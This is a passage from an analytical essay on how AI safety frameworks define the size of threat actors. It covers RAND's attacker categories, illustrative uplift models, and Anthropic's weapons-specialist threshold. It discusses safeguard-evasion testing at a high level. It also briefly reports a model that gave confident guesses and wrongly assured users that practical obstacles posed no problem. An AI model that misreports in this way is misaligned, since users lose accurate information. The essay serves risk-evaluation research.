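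A model can also help groups without helping individuals. The Forum points out that information alone may not get anyone past practical obstacles such as access to a laboratory. A lone beginner without a laboratory might fail however good the model's explanations were, while a group that had one could use the same explanations.

All four rows of the table of readings are therefore possible when the question is uplift. If a trial finds large uplift for lone graduates, that answers the question on the "either" reading without a test of teams. If it finds none, teams might still gain uplift. A group's greater ability doesn't imply that the model adds at least as much to what it can do.

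### RAND's categories for attackers

Developers already use a definition with numbers in the part of their frameworks that covers theft of model weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND consulted experts and sorted attacks on AI companies into five "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) reproduces the definitions and applies them to the theft of AI companies' research techniques.

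| Category | People | Skill | Time | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 1 | Some limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Many hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | 1 | Broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Many individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | 10 | Experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organizations; also insiders |
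| OC4 | 100 | Experience in a variety of relevant professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 | Years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | Top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The figures in RAND's scale measure an operation's capability and do not limit how many people may take part. Each category covers operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" the people in the table. If one hacker used a model to do the work of ten professionals, the operation would belong in OC3 even though the team had one member. Team size, meaning the number of people who knowingly take part, becomes a less reliable guide to capability as AI takes over more of the work.

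The scale also makes it hard to isolate the effect of headcount, because the other resources generally rise with it. The budget per person is $1,000 in OC1, $10,000 in OC2, $100,000 in OC3 and OC4, and $1 million in OC5. Skill, time and existing infrastructure generally rise too. Between OC1 and OC2, everything increases except the number of people. The table has no obvious place for ten beginners with $1,000 between them, or for one rich expert who can spare three years.

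RAND's 2024 report lists funding, expertise, workforce size, existing access and infrastructure as separate ways in which attackers differ, then combines them into one scale so that readers can make rough comparisons. It describes the categories as thresholds along a continuum, and advises readers to choose the one that best fits the attacker they have in mind and adjust their defenses where the details differ. The experts RAND consulted agreed more about what the three weaker categories could do than about the two stronger ones, so the scale may be most dependable for small teams.

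OC3 contains the clearest exception to classifying attackers by group size, because it includes both groups of about ten professionals and a single insider, such as a senior researcher at the company under attack. An insider may have much less money and hacking skill, but already has access to sensitive systems. RAND groups the two together because a robust defense against either requires a comparable investment, although some of the measures are different.

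Some attacks hardly depend on the attacker's category. In the 2026 study, experts judged that even OC1 attackers could exploit several weaknesses, mainly because these result from human or organizational failures at the target. Examples from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include exposed credentials and former employees.

### How Google and Anthropic use the scale

RAND pairs each category with a security level. For example, Security Level 3 (SL3) should probably stop OC3 attackers. Google and Anthropic both refer to these levels when they recommend protections for model weights, which brings RAND's numbers into frameworks that otherwise include no numbers describing attackers.

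Google recommends Security Level 2+ (SL2 with additional measures) for a model at its CBRN threshold. It acknowledges that a leak could be very damaging, since defenses against some of these weapons are hard to build. But it does not recommend the full SL3, because it thinks the "low to medium resourced actors" in its threshold are unlikely to carry out a theft on the level of an OC3 group.

Google's argument is reasonable if "medium resourced" means well below $1 million and ten experienced professionals. But Google gives no upper limit, and RAND includes well-resourced terrorist organizations in OC3. If a group with that much money and expertise counted as medium resourced, Google's reason for stopping short of SL3 would not apply to it.

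Google also refers to OC3 "groups" in its argument, which leaves out the insiders in that category, who could include an employee with no money and no accomplices. Google addresses insiders through the additional measures in Level 2+, which may include background checks and teams that look for insider threats. Without those measures, its argument would cover only part of OC3.

Anthropic uses RAND's scale to include larger attackers. It recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for models that can help create new kinds of weapon and for those that can automate the work of large research teams. RAND designed that level to stop most standard OC4 operations, which are comparable to a hundred people working for a year with up to $10 million. The attackers in Anthropic's framework therefore range from one graduate to roughly a hundred state-backed professionals, though the framework itself does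 not give the second number.

SL4 is below the top of the scale. At the automated research threshold, Anthropic recommends an argument that covers teams backed by "top-tier states". A top-priority operation by such a state, with the equivalent of about a thousand people, would fall into OC5. Anthropic partly allows for this by basing the requirement on the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. So size is not the only test, since Anthropic would not require companies to treat others inside the regime, however large, as threats to their weights.

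### Whether to state a number

RAND's example shows that a developer could put numbers on the actors in its thresholds too. Published critics of the frameworks have mostly objected to other kinds of vagueness, but some of their objections also apply to headcount. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, argues that OpenAI's threshold for helping novices could mean enabling 0.01% of them or 100%.

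The same critique also discusses the number of separate teams. OpenAI suggests that the frequency of jailbreaks in past releases could be evidence that its safeguards work. The critic argues that this makes little sense if misuse by even one team is unacceptable, because one sophisticated team could break through repeatedly. It would make more sense if OpenAI worried only about misuse by something like a hundred teams and could accept misuse by a few. A framework that specifies team size would still need to specify what share of people, and how many teams, the developer has in mind.

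*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a 2026 assessment by a member of the research organization GovAI, similarly complains that Google does not explain how "significant" harm differs from "severe" harm in practice. It generally welcomes the update but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. Because the framework does not define "low to medium resourced" actors, Google also has to judge who fits that description.

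The main argument for specifying a number of people is that it would make tests comparable. If one company tests lone graduates and another tests teams of five, their results may differ even when their models are equally capable. The Frontier Model Forum makes this point about the word "significant", which may be too subjective to allow reliable comparisons between companies. RAND warns more generally that when organizations define their own security needs without a shared way to calibrate them, they can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what is enough.

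A number would also prevent some disputes, which matter more now that the frameworks have, as Williams and Freund note, served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU. When officials check a company's claims against its own policy, the company can defend any reading that fits the wording, and "groups" can be read in many ways.

One argument against specifying a number of people is that it would exclude some dangerous groups. A threshold for "one to five people" would not cover a team of six. A developer could then argue that a model was below the threshold because its trial had found uplift only in teams of six, even if those teams had become dangerous. People would also dispute whom to count, such as a friend who helped for one weekend or a supplier who half suspected the purpose.

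A cutoff would also look more precise than the evidence behind it. Nobody has shown that groups of five and six differ in any important way, and two well-chosen people may be more capable than ten others. A cutoff could also become outdated. Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity and concluded that older ways of telling high-risk from low-risk actors had become less effective, because AI can now link many parts of an attack. A limit based on how many people such work used to take might exclude the wrong actors within a year or two.

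In October 2024, Anthropic removed figures from its testing rules, including a requirement to use 1% of computing power for drawing out a model's abilities and a sixfold safety buffer. It said that specific methods may become outdated, and that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to say precisely how large a buffer should be.

Anthropic's current threshold for automated AI research includes numbers. One way to meet it is for AI to double the rate of progress. Anthropic revised or clarified the threshold in April and July 2026 and admits that it has been difficult to put into practice. These revisions can also be seen as an argument for using numbers, since the difficulty might have gone unnoticed with a vaguer threshold.

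Developers have responded to the charge of vagueness in general terms, without addressing team size. Google says its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis because the science of AI risk assessment is still developing. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It hopes its recommendations will become more specific over time, and it thinks third parties should ultimately decide which safety arguments are adequate. Those third parties would still have to decide what "relatively small" means.

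The objections apply much more strongly to a number in the threshold itself than to a number in the description of a test. A developer could keep "individuals or groups" in its threshold and commit to testing at least a lone graduate and a team of four graduates, each with a stated budget and deadline. Companies that used the same reference teams could compare results, and evidence that a team of six had become dangerous would still count. Two trials would cost more than one. Developers might also tune their safeguards to the chosen teams, so someone would have to vary the teams from time to time. Google could adopt this approach without changing its threshold, because it already relies on "reference scenarios" and would only have to publish the number of people in each.

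## How team size changes measured uplift

A simple mathematical model, using only invented numbers, shows how much uplift can vary with team size and why larger teams sometimes gain at least as much as smaller ones.

### Covering every skill

Suppose a project needs k skills, and each person has any given skill with probability p, whatever else they or their colleagues know. A team of n people succeeds if at least one member has each skill. The chance that all n members lack a particular skill is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that someone has it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The team needs this to hold for all k skills:

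chance of success = (1 − (1 − p)^n)^k

If a task requires five skills and each person independently has each skill with probability 0.3, a lone person has all five with probability 0.002. In a team of three, the probability that at least one member has a given skill is 0.657, so the team covers all five with probability 0.122. A team of ten covers all five with probability 0.867.

Now suppose an AI model supplies two of the skills. The team only has to cover the other three, so the exponent falls from five to three. If the AI supplies all five, every team succeeds.

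| Team size | No AI | AI supplies two skills | Absolute uplift | Relative uplift | Absolute uplift if AI supplies all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.027 | 0.025 | 11 times | 0.998 |
| 3 | 0.122 | 0.284 | 0.161 | 2.3 times | 0.878 |
| 10 | 0.867 | 0.918 | 0.051 | 1.06 times | 0.133 |

When the AI supplies two skills, the lone person gains most in relative terms and the team of three gains most in absolute terms. The lone person's chance of success rises elevenfold but stays below 3%, because he probably still lacks one of the other three skills. The group of ten gains little because it probably had all five already. When the AI supplies all five skills, the lone person gains most on both measures.

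This matters for a phrase such as "significantly more likely". If a developer took the phrase to mean at least doubling the chance of success, the two-skill AI would count as significant help for both the lone person and the team of three. If the phrase meant a gain of at least ten percentage points, the AI would count as significant help only for the team of three.

In this model, relative uplift always falls as teams grow, however many skills the AI supplies. Absolute uplift rises and then falls, unless the AI supplies all five skills. It peaks for teams that often fail because they lack one or two skills. When the AI supplies two skills, the peak is 0.185, for teams of four. The peak moves toward smaller teams as the AI supplies more skills. The largest gain goes to teams of five when the AI supplies one skill, teams of four when it supplies two or three, teams of three when it supplies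 four, and individuals when it supplies all five. A developer that always tested the same size of team could therefore miss the actors its newest model helps most.

Team size also affects how easily a trial can detect uplift. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain from two skills at the usual 5% significance level, a trial would need roughly 370 people working alone with the AI and another 370 working alone without it. With teams of three, it would need about 95 teams on each side, and with groups of ten, more than 570 groups, or 5,700 people. A trial with a dozen teams on each side could easily miss a real effect.

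### From one team to a population

A developer also has to consider how many actors of each kind there are. The total risk is a sum over team sizes:

total risk = sum of (number of actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × harm per success)

Suppose that every year 1,000 individuals, 50 teams of three and five groups of ten make one attempt each, and that every success does the same harm.

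| Team size | Number of actors | Successes a year, no AI | Successes a year, two skills supplied | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2.4 | 27.0 | 24.6 |
| 3 | 50 | 6.1 | 14.2 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 5 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 0.3 |

Individuals go from the smallest source of harm to the largest, even though each is still only a tenth as likely to succeed as a team of three. They account for more of the increase than these teams whenever there are at least seven individuals for every team of three. But the teams would account for more if a successful team did more than about three times as much damage as a successful individual.

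AI could change the other terms too. If a better chance of success led another 2,000 people to try alone, successes by individuals would rise to 81 a year. Existing teams might also split up. Three people who each have an AI that supplies two of the five skills can expect a total of 0.08 successes if they work separately and 0.28 as a team, so they do better together. If the AI supplies four skills, they can expect 0.90 successes separately and 0.66 as a team. Small teams could then split into a larger number of individuals working alone, without anyone new joining.

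### How far the assumptions matter

The formula treats skills as independent, which they rarely are. If all the members have identical skills, a team of three has the same 0.002 chance as one person and gets the same elevenfold uplift. Skills may also cluster within a person. If 30% of people had all five skills and everyone else had none, an AI that supplied two would help nobody, because anyone who lacked those two would also lack the other three.

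Team members are seldom equally skilled. Suppose a team has one specialist, who has each skill with probability 0.8, and two helpers, who each have it with probability 0.05. The average probability is 0.3, but the team's chance of success without AI is 0.37, three times that of a team whose three members each have a probability of 0.3. An evaluator who described teams by their average skill would treat the two teams as the same.

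The finding that lone people gain most from an AI that supplies every skill is the most fragile, because it depends on knowledge being the only barrier. Suppose an actor also needs premises and equipment, which 5% of lone people, 20% of teams of three and 80% of groups of ten can obtain. Absolute uplift from an AI that supplies all five skills then falls to 0.05 for the lone person, 0.18 for the team of three and 0.11 for the group of ten. Relative uplift does not change, because the extra barrier reduces the chance of success by the same proportion with and without the AI. A developer that reported only relative uplift would miss the effect of the barrier.

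An unreliable AI has a similar effect, because colleagues remain useful as long as the AI sometimes fails. If it has a 0.8 chance of supplying each of the five skills, and a member who has a skill can make up for the AI's failure, the lone person gains 0.47 and the team of three gains 0.58.

Finally, the formula ignores the risks of working together. Suppose each pair of members has a 2% chance of a quarrel that ends the project. A team of three has only three pairs, so its chance of success falls slightly. A group of ten has 45 pairs, and its chance of success without AI drops from 0.87 to 0.35. Even with an AI that supplied everything, the group would succeed only 40% of the time, while a person working alone would always succeed. Each accomplice might also expose the plan.

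### Ransomware gangs as single actors

Published risk models use the same basic multiplication, mostly for cyberattacks. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that trials with human participants are more common for CBRN weapons, presumably because reliable risk estimates are scarce.

The most detailed of the cyber models comes from SaferAI, a research organization. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack. For each, it multiplies the number of actors, the attempts per actor per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post about the project, explains that separating the number of actors from the attempts per actor shows whether AI brings in new attackers or leads existing ones to attack more often.

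They based their actors on RAND's categories but widened OC2 from one person to "about 1–3 individuals". *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) similarly groups solo actors and small teams together as highly skilled individuals. In the skill model, a team of three is fifty times as likely as one person to succeed without AI, so a single estimate for both could hide a large difference.

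SaferAI's fully worked example concerns ransomware gangs that attack small and medium-sized companies, and it counts each gang of about ten people as one actor. Murray and colleagues started from roughly 700 affiliates, meaning gangs or individuals who rent ransomware from a larger operator. They assumed that about 200 were ten-person gangs and the other 500 had one or two members. They estimated that ten of the 200 gangs carry out this kind of attack, with a plausible range of one to 40.

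Group size matters most in the estimate of how many attacks a ten-person gang attempts in a year. The first calculation assumed that one attempt takes about five person-days and that six of the ten members work on attacks, which would allow six attempts a week. This was halved to three a week, or about 150 a year, on the expectation that a gang of ten would struggle to manage six and that members would sometimes have to wait for each other. A second calculation multiplied about 35 attempts per person by ten, giving 350. It implicitly assumes that ten people do ten times as much as one, while the first allows for coordination costs. The final estimate was 200 a year, with a range of 75 to 500.

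The model has no variable for team size in its calculation of the chance of success. Experts estimated the chance that the gang as a whole would complete each step of an attack, given success at the previous step, and the model multiplies these estimates together. This resembles the skill formula, except that none of the terms here depends on the number of members. Testing whether AI would let three people do the work of ten would require writing a new scenario and asking the experts again.

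The results only weakly support the idea that lone attackers gain most in relative terms. With the AI available in October 2025, estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios, and the largest increase relative to the baseline was for a lone amateur committing invoice fraud. But the other scenarios showed no consistent pattern from weaker to stronger actors, and the scenarios differ in target and type of attack as well as team size. For eight of the nine scenarios, the AI-related estimates came from AI models simulating experts. For the remaining scenario, nine human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large.

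A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* doubts that one learns much by multiplying a chance of success by the numbers of actors and attacks, and would rather ask experts directly about the outcome. Krys, one of the model's creators, quotes another objection, that the number of attacks might rise sharply once an attack became very profitable. The number of attempts would then depend on the chance of success, so analysts could not estimate the two separately. Both criticisms are fair, but a direct estimate of total risk would not show whether the experts had lone attackers or gangs in mind.

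SaferAI also points out that data on the number and size of criminal groups are sparse because criminals do not publish their organizational structures. In addition, a small gang, or one person, can rent skills that a member must have under the formula. For example, a ransomware operator may write the software, negotiate with victims and launder the money for its affiliates.

### A model with no teams

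*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) covers a single kind of actor, the "novice", which it treats as equivalent to "lone wolf". It defines a novice as an individual with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt as spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

One risk model uses time spent instead of skills. Its first curve gives a novice's chance of success for each amount of time spent, and its second gives the share of novices willing to spend that long. The model combines the two curves to estimate risk. Uplift is the risk with the safeguarded AI minus the risk without it, so it is an absolute difference, whereas SaferAI reports ratios.

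Such a model could represent a team as extra hours, with three people working for a month counting as three months of one person's work. That would be reasonable for work that people can divide up, but it would understate the value of a colleague who knows something the others would take years to learn.

One of the safety case's main claims is that the AI can pose the relevant risks only by helping novices along one particular route. This assumes that the AI gives no dangerous help to teams, which a developer would have to show separately. The safety case also compares each tester who tries to get past the safeguards with an individual novice, so a team that shared its discoveries might get further than estimated.

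### Computer worms, from one hacker to a thousand

The most useful figures for comparing team sizes come from *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026). The paper studies data-destroying worms, which are programs that spread by themselves between computers. Building one requires what the paper calls an elite exploit, a tool that can take over widely used software without any action by the victim, and work on the rest of the worm. Halstead, Righetti and a small panel estimated whether actors of different sizes could do each part within a year.

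The table below uses their estimates to show what would happen if AI supplied only the exploit. The chance without help is the product of their median estimates for the two parts, and the chance with help is their estimate for the second part alone. The numbers of actors come from their survey.

| Actor | Estimated number | Able without help | Able if given the exploit | Absolute uplift (percentage points) | Relative uplift | Newly able actors |
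|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone hobbyist | About 1 million | About 0% | 1% | 1 | Undefined | About 10,000 |
| Lone professional | 10,000–100,000 | 0.008% | 8% | 8 | 1,000 times | 800–8,000 |
| Ten experienced hackers | 100–1,000 | 2% | 33% | 31 | 17 times | 31–310 |
| 100 state hackers | 10–50 | 33% | 100% | 67 | 3 times | 7–34 |
| 1,000 state hackers | About 5 | 95% | 100% | 5 | 1.05 times | Fewer than one |

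The pattern is the same as in the invented example. Among actors with any chance of success to begin with, relative uplift is greatest for the lone professional, while absolute uplift is greatest in the middle of the range, for teams of a hundred. Lone hackers far outnumber all the other actors. Skill and money also rise with headcount in these categories, so team size is not the only cause of the differences. Actors who are able to build a worm also may not want to release one.

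The last column depends heavily on very small probabilities. The median among the four experts in the survey's second round was 0% for lone professionals, even with the exploit, and 5% for teams of ten. On those figures, none of the newly able actors are lone hackers, and most are teams of ten or a hundred. But the 0% could be a chance of 0.4% rounded down, which would mean 400 people among 100,000 hackers. So experts who agree that a lone hacker would almost certainly fail may disagree about whether lone hackers are the main danger.

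Halstead and Righetti multiplied the chance that a randomly chosen actor in a class is capable by the chance that at least one actor in the class is willing, and then by the damage. For simplicity, they assumed that all actors in a class are equally capable. They did not include a separate term for the number of actors, though they acknowledge in a footnote that doing so might have been better. Suppose ten lone hackers are willing to build a worm, and each independently has a 25% chance of being able to. The chance that at least one of them can is 94%, but a calculation that treats the class as a unit gives 25%.

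They compared their calculation with direct estimates, as the commenter on SaferAI's work recommends. They asked respondents to imagine a study in which AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled individual hackers to develop elite exploits within three months. The risk model implied roughly $1–10 billion a year in extra expected damage from the first major worm. Respondents' direct answers about the overall risk implied a roughly three- to fivefold increase. The two methods give broadly similar estimates of the scale of the danger, but neither measures how much of it comes from people working alone.

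A leak in April 2017 provides a rough test of what happens when everyone receives one missing skill. Hackers published elite exploits stolen from the US National Security Agency, and within about two months North Korea and Russia had used them in the WannaCry and NotPetya worms. No lone hacker released anything as damaging, although lone hackers far outnumbered states and some would probably have been willing. This suggests that the remaining work was still too hard for them, at least in the short time before most users installed the update that fixed the flaws. But an AI model that could write elite exploits would probably also be good at the remaining programming, so it could supply more of the missing skills than the leak did.

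## AI in place of a missing specialist

The hackers who used the leaked exploits in 2017 all received the same finished tool. An AI model can help a team in more varied ways, by making existing members faster, teaching one of them a new skill, or doing the work of someone the team lacks (substitution).

Suppose three editors at a small publisher want to bring out a Finnish novel in English, but none of them reads Finnish. A model that can translate the novel lets them start right away. A model that teaches Finnish might help in a few years, and one that proofreads quickly is no use until they have a translation.

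Only substitution changes the team's effective make-up, meaning the set of jobs that people or the model are doing. Three editors who work faster are still only editing. If one of them learns Finnish, the team gains a skill, but she has to give up some editing to translate. If the model translates, all three can keep editing and the team works roughly like a team of four, though it still has three members.

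The skill formula treats teaching and substitution alike, since either fills in a missing skill. But a developer can withdraw substitution more easily than teaching. If the developer closes the publisher's account, an editor who has learned Finnish from the model still knows it, but a team that relied on the model to translate loses that ability. Cutting off a dangerous team can therefore work even late in a project if the team used the model in place of a specialist and has no stolen copy of it.

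Real use mixes the three roles. Anthropic's *Economic Research* found that in a typical coding session, people make most decisions about what to do and Claude makes most decisions about how to do it. Claude therefore comes close to substituting for a programmer, but not for the person who decides what to build.

### Anthropic's second weapons threshold

Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons now depends on whether a model can substitute for a missing specialist. The earlier version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, covered any model that could "significantly help" threat actors such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Such help includes all three roles, so a model that only saved a capable team some time could arguably qualify.

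Anthropic ran into this problem within two months. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the report that accompanies a new model), Anthropic conceded that on a very literal reading of the threshold, this model and many others already gave the relevant actors significant help by raising general productivity. It did not count the threshold as crossed, because it had meant a much larger step, such as continuous access to a world-leading expert. It said it would probably revise the wording. Version 3.3 followed in May.

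| | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Version 3.3, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Threat actors, for example "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | "a well-resourced team" |
| What the model does | Helps significantly | Substitutes for scarce expertise |
| What the team achieves | Creates or obtains a weapon and deploys it | Completes the whole project, from design to deployment |
| Severity | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
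| Baseline in the policy | None stated | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic described the change as a clarification and argued that its earlier reasons for placing models below the threshold would still hold. That fairly describes what the company had meant, but the new wording is narrower in that it now excludes models that only speed up a team, however great the speed-up, and broader in that the weapon no longer has to be far worse than COVID-19.

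The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts substitution as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. He also expects developers to revise any threshold that a seemingly harmless model technically crosses, and thinks the bar for such revisions should be much higher, especially when a decision is pending. The sequence of events here fits his description, though Anthropic had at least announced the problem before fixing it.

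#### The footnotes

Much of the new threshold's content is in its footnotes. The first sets the severity, and the second describes a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. Anthropic explains that it has in mind teams that would be realistic for actual threat actors. The evaluator can therefore assume money and trained staff, and only has to consider what happens when such a team lacks one outstanding person.

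The third footnote concerns the word "otherwise". The team must be able to do something that would otherwise require recruiting a specialist, for example if only the AI models of 2023 were available. A team that already employs such a specialist does not meet the threshold, because it does not need to recruit one.

The last footnote gives hundreds as an example of how many suitable specialists there might be. Suppose, for illustration, that one specialist in a thousand would knowingly join a weapons project. Among 300 specialists, the chance that at least one is willing is about 26%. If 10,000 people had the necessary knowledge, about ten would be willing, so a model that could replace them would make much less difference.

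### The argument and its weak points

The case for worrying that a model could replace a missing specialist has four premises: that scarce expertise is the main barrier to new weapons of this kind, that the people who have it are hard to recruit, that a model can do their part of the work, and that a team without a specialist can tell the model's good advice from its bad advice.

#### Expertise as the main barrier

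A weapons project needs more than knowledge. Anthropic lists hands-on laboratory knowledge, operational constraints and the difficulty of acquiring materials among the factors that separate a model's measured uplift from real-world risk, and says they remain hard to quantify. A team that would fail for one of these reasons would still fail even if AI perfectly replaced the missing specialist.

The usual answer is that the threshold assumes a well-resourced team, which can buy equipment and hire people with hands-on skills. This answer covers some of the obstacles. It also makes the premise partly a matter of definition, since the threshold covers only expertise that is "currently the primary barrier". If the main barrier turned out to be something else, a model that removed it would not reach the threshold, which is roughly thezvi's worry.

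Anthropic's estimates, which thezvi quotes from the August 2026 risk report, show how much depends on the other steps. Anthropic puts the chance that a given threat actor makes an attempt at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or not, at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. The overall range he quotes, 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, is ten times as high at both ends, which would fit about ten such actors.

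Substituting AI for a missing specialist directly affects the middle step, the chance of success. If that chance rose from 1% to 10% and the other steps stayed the same, the total would rise tenfold. But the first step, the chance of an attempt, might rise too. Thezvi argues that a large state would be much more likely to try if it believed it could often succeed.

#### Recruiting the specialist

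A government can train its own specialists or order existing ones to take part. In a discussion of the biology safeguards on its Fable 5 model, Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical programs. These programs presumably employ some of the scarce experts already, so the assumption that an actor lacks a specialist is weakest for governments, which have the most money.

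This leaves a middle group that has the money to run the project but cannot hire the specialist it needs. Newer state programs and a few very well-funded private groups might fit. The size of this group is uncertain, but a model would matter most to it, because weaker actors also lack other things and stronger ones already have the specialist.

The model could still save time for a state that already has a specialist. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic says it is uncertain how much a model might accelerate actors with existing expertise. Thezvi objects that making such work a lot easier matters even if the actor could have done it anyway. The current threshold does not count such help, so a developer would need another threshold, or at least a separate argument, to address it.

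#### Doing the specialist's work

A leading specialist knows which of ten plausible ideas deserves a year of work, and may know from experience why an experiment that looks right on paper keeps failing. Much of this is tacit skill, which people acquire by practice and find hard to put into words, so a model trained mostly on text could miss it.

One reply is that the team can divide the specialist's job, with the recent PhDs doing the laboratory work and the model supplying the knowledge and the plan. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, go further and conclude from a set of examples that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. If they are right, tacit skill is less of a barrier than many people assume. But guiding someone through a task is easier than replacing a world-leading expert, particularly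 when the weapon is new and nobody has written down how to make it.

Judgement is harder to divide than laboratory work because it affects every step. Anthropic's testers have also found it to be the models' weakest area so far.

#### Telling good advice from bad

The three editors cannot read Finnish, so they cannot check the translation. If the model turned a sarcastic remark into a sincere one, the English would still read well and the mistake would go to print. A weapons team without a specialist has the same problem, and a mistake may delay it by months.

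Anthropic reports that, in testing of Claude Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught its errors more often, while users who did not carried the errors forward. Some figures in its answers were guesses. It also assured users that practical obstacles were not a problem, until someone pressed it.

There is some contrary evidence from programming. Anthropic's study of coding sessions found that people with more expertise in a subject succeed more often, but the gap between intermediate and expert users is modest. A recent PhD is at least an intermediate user. But programmers can run their code and see at once whether it works, while biologists seldom get such quick or clear results.

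A team would also struggle to check a human specialist. The editors who hire a translator, for example, cannot check her work and rely on her reputation. So the fourth premise may be too strong. If a model were as reliable as a good specialist, a team could follow its advice without understanding it. Current models are less reliable than that, so the premise still matters, but it will matter less as they improve.

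### How Anthropic has applied the threshold

Anthropic has so far placed each of its models below the second weapons threshold. Its reasons have shifted from the models' knowledge to the quality of their judgement.

#### February to May 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) compared the AI to a team of world-class experts who help with ideas, design and revision. It focused on moderately well-resourced programs. Smaller groups and individuals would become relevant once AI was capable enough to make the threat plausible.

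Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model at the time, already beat people on several tests. It scored 0.603 on questions about the creative engineering of harmless biological agents, while people with PhDs scored 0.14. Anthropic regarded this as a weak signal because nobody knew what score would correspond to the threshold.

Anthropic put more weight on tests involving people. In an uplift trial designed by the consultancy Deloitte, PhD-level experts used AI to plan a difficult virology task. Their plans averaged 5.6 critical failures, above the minimum of 1.8 that Anthropic required to rule out the dangerous capability. A second trial asked experts for detailed reports on new biological workflows, and no report worried all of the reviewers. Specialists who spent two days trying to get dangerous help from the model found it useful for speed and breadth but poor at separating valuable ideas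 from implausible ones.

In terms of the three roles, the model made experts faster without replacing the best of them. Anthropic rated the risk as low, but with substantial uncertainty, and said it had not yet worked out in detail which kinds of help would matter most.

In April, Anthropic asked experts to rate Mythos Preview against human experts on a scale from 0 to 4. A score of 1 means the model is comparable to a junior specialist with a year or two of experience, 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighboring fields, 3 means it resembles a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 means it offers rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. Only a 4 corresponds to the threshold. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a digest of the system card, the median rating was 2 and no expert gave a 4.

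The same digest reports an average of 4.3 critical failures in the virology planning trial, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6. The February report had given 5.6, so the two trials were probably not identical. By either figure, the newer model's users made fewer critical mistakes, but still far more than 1.8. These numbers indicate whether a plan would be likely to work, but not whose work the model did. Fewer mistakes could mean that the model replaced a colleague or that it left people more time to check their plans.

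In May, Opus 4.8 became the first of these models to be assessed under the new wording. Anthropic ran only automated tests, with no human trials, because it judged the model weaker overall than Mythos Preview. That was reasonable, but it meant that the first decision about substitution used no new evidence from people trying to work without a specialist.

#### August 2026 and Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report came closer to treating the threshold as crossed. According to a news report carried by Webull, the company now acts as though its models can significantly assist relevant threat actors with chemical or biological weapons, which corresponds to the phrase "significant help" in version 3.0. But it did not say that the models can replace the scarce expertise needed for new weapons of either kind.

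Part of Anthropic's argument was that poor strategic judgement made it unlikely that anyone would gain much from a single exchange with a model. Thezvi replies that an actor may have only one or two specific gaps, which a single answer could fill. In the skill formula, too, the largest absolute gains go to teams that nearly have everything they need. His objection is a good reason not to rely on weak strategy alone, though an actor with such a small gap may not have needed a world-leading specialist.

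The system card for Mythos 5.1, which came after the August report, contains the most direct evidence on whether AI can stand in for a missing specialist. Anthropic and a firm called Frontier Design Group ran an exercise that paired each of five biologists with PhDs with an expert in using AI. The pairs had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists.

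The specialist teams scored slightly higher because they noticed technical details that the model had missed, such as a conflict between two ways of protecting the plant. However, the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

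This striking result suggests that AI can substitute for a missing specialist, but with only five teams, one unusually good biologist could change the ranking. The specialists were not necessarily among the few hundred best in the world. Every team had the model, so the only evidence of how the generalists would have done without it is what the participants themselves believed. Each team had also gained a different kind of specialist, someone who knew how to use the AI, although such people are presumably much easier to recruit.

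A fuller test would compare three kinds of team: one without the specialist, one with the specialist, and one with the model instead. Evaluators could then calculate how much of the specialist's contribution the model had replaced:

share replaced = (success with model − success with neither) / (success with specialist − success with neither)

Suppose teams succeed 10% of the time with neither a specialist nor the model, 50% with only the specialist and 40% with only the model. The model then provides three quarters of the improvement that the specialist does. A model that only made people faster could also raise the success rate, so the teams would need enough time that speed hardly mattered. Anthropic's exercise had no teams with neither, and its specialists also had the model.

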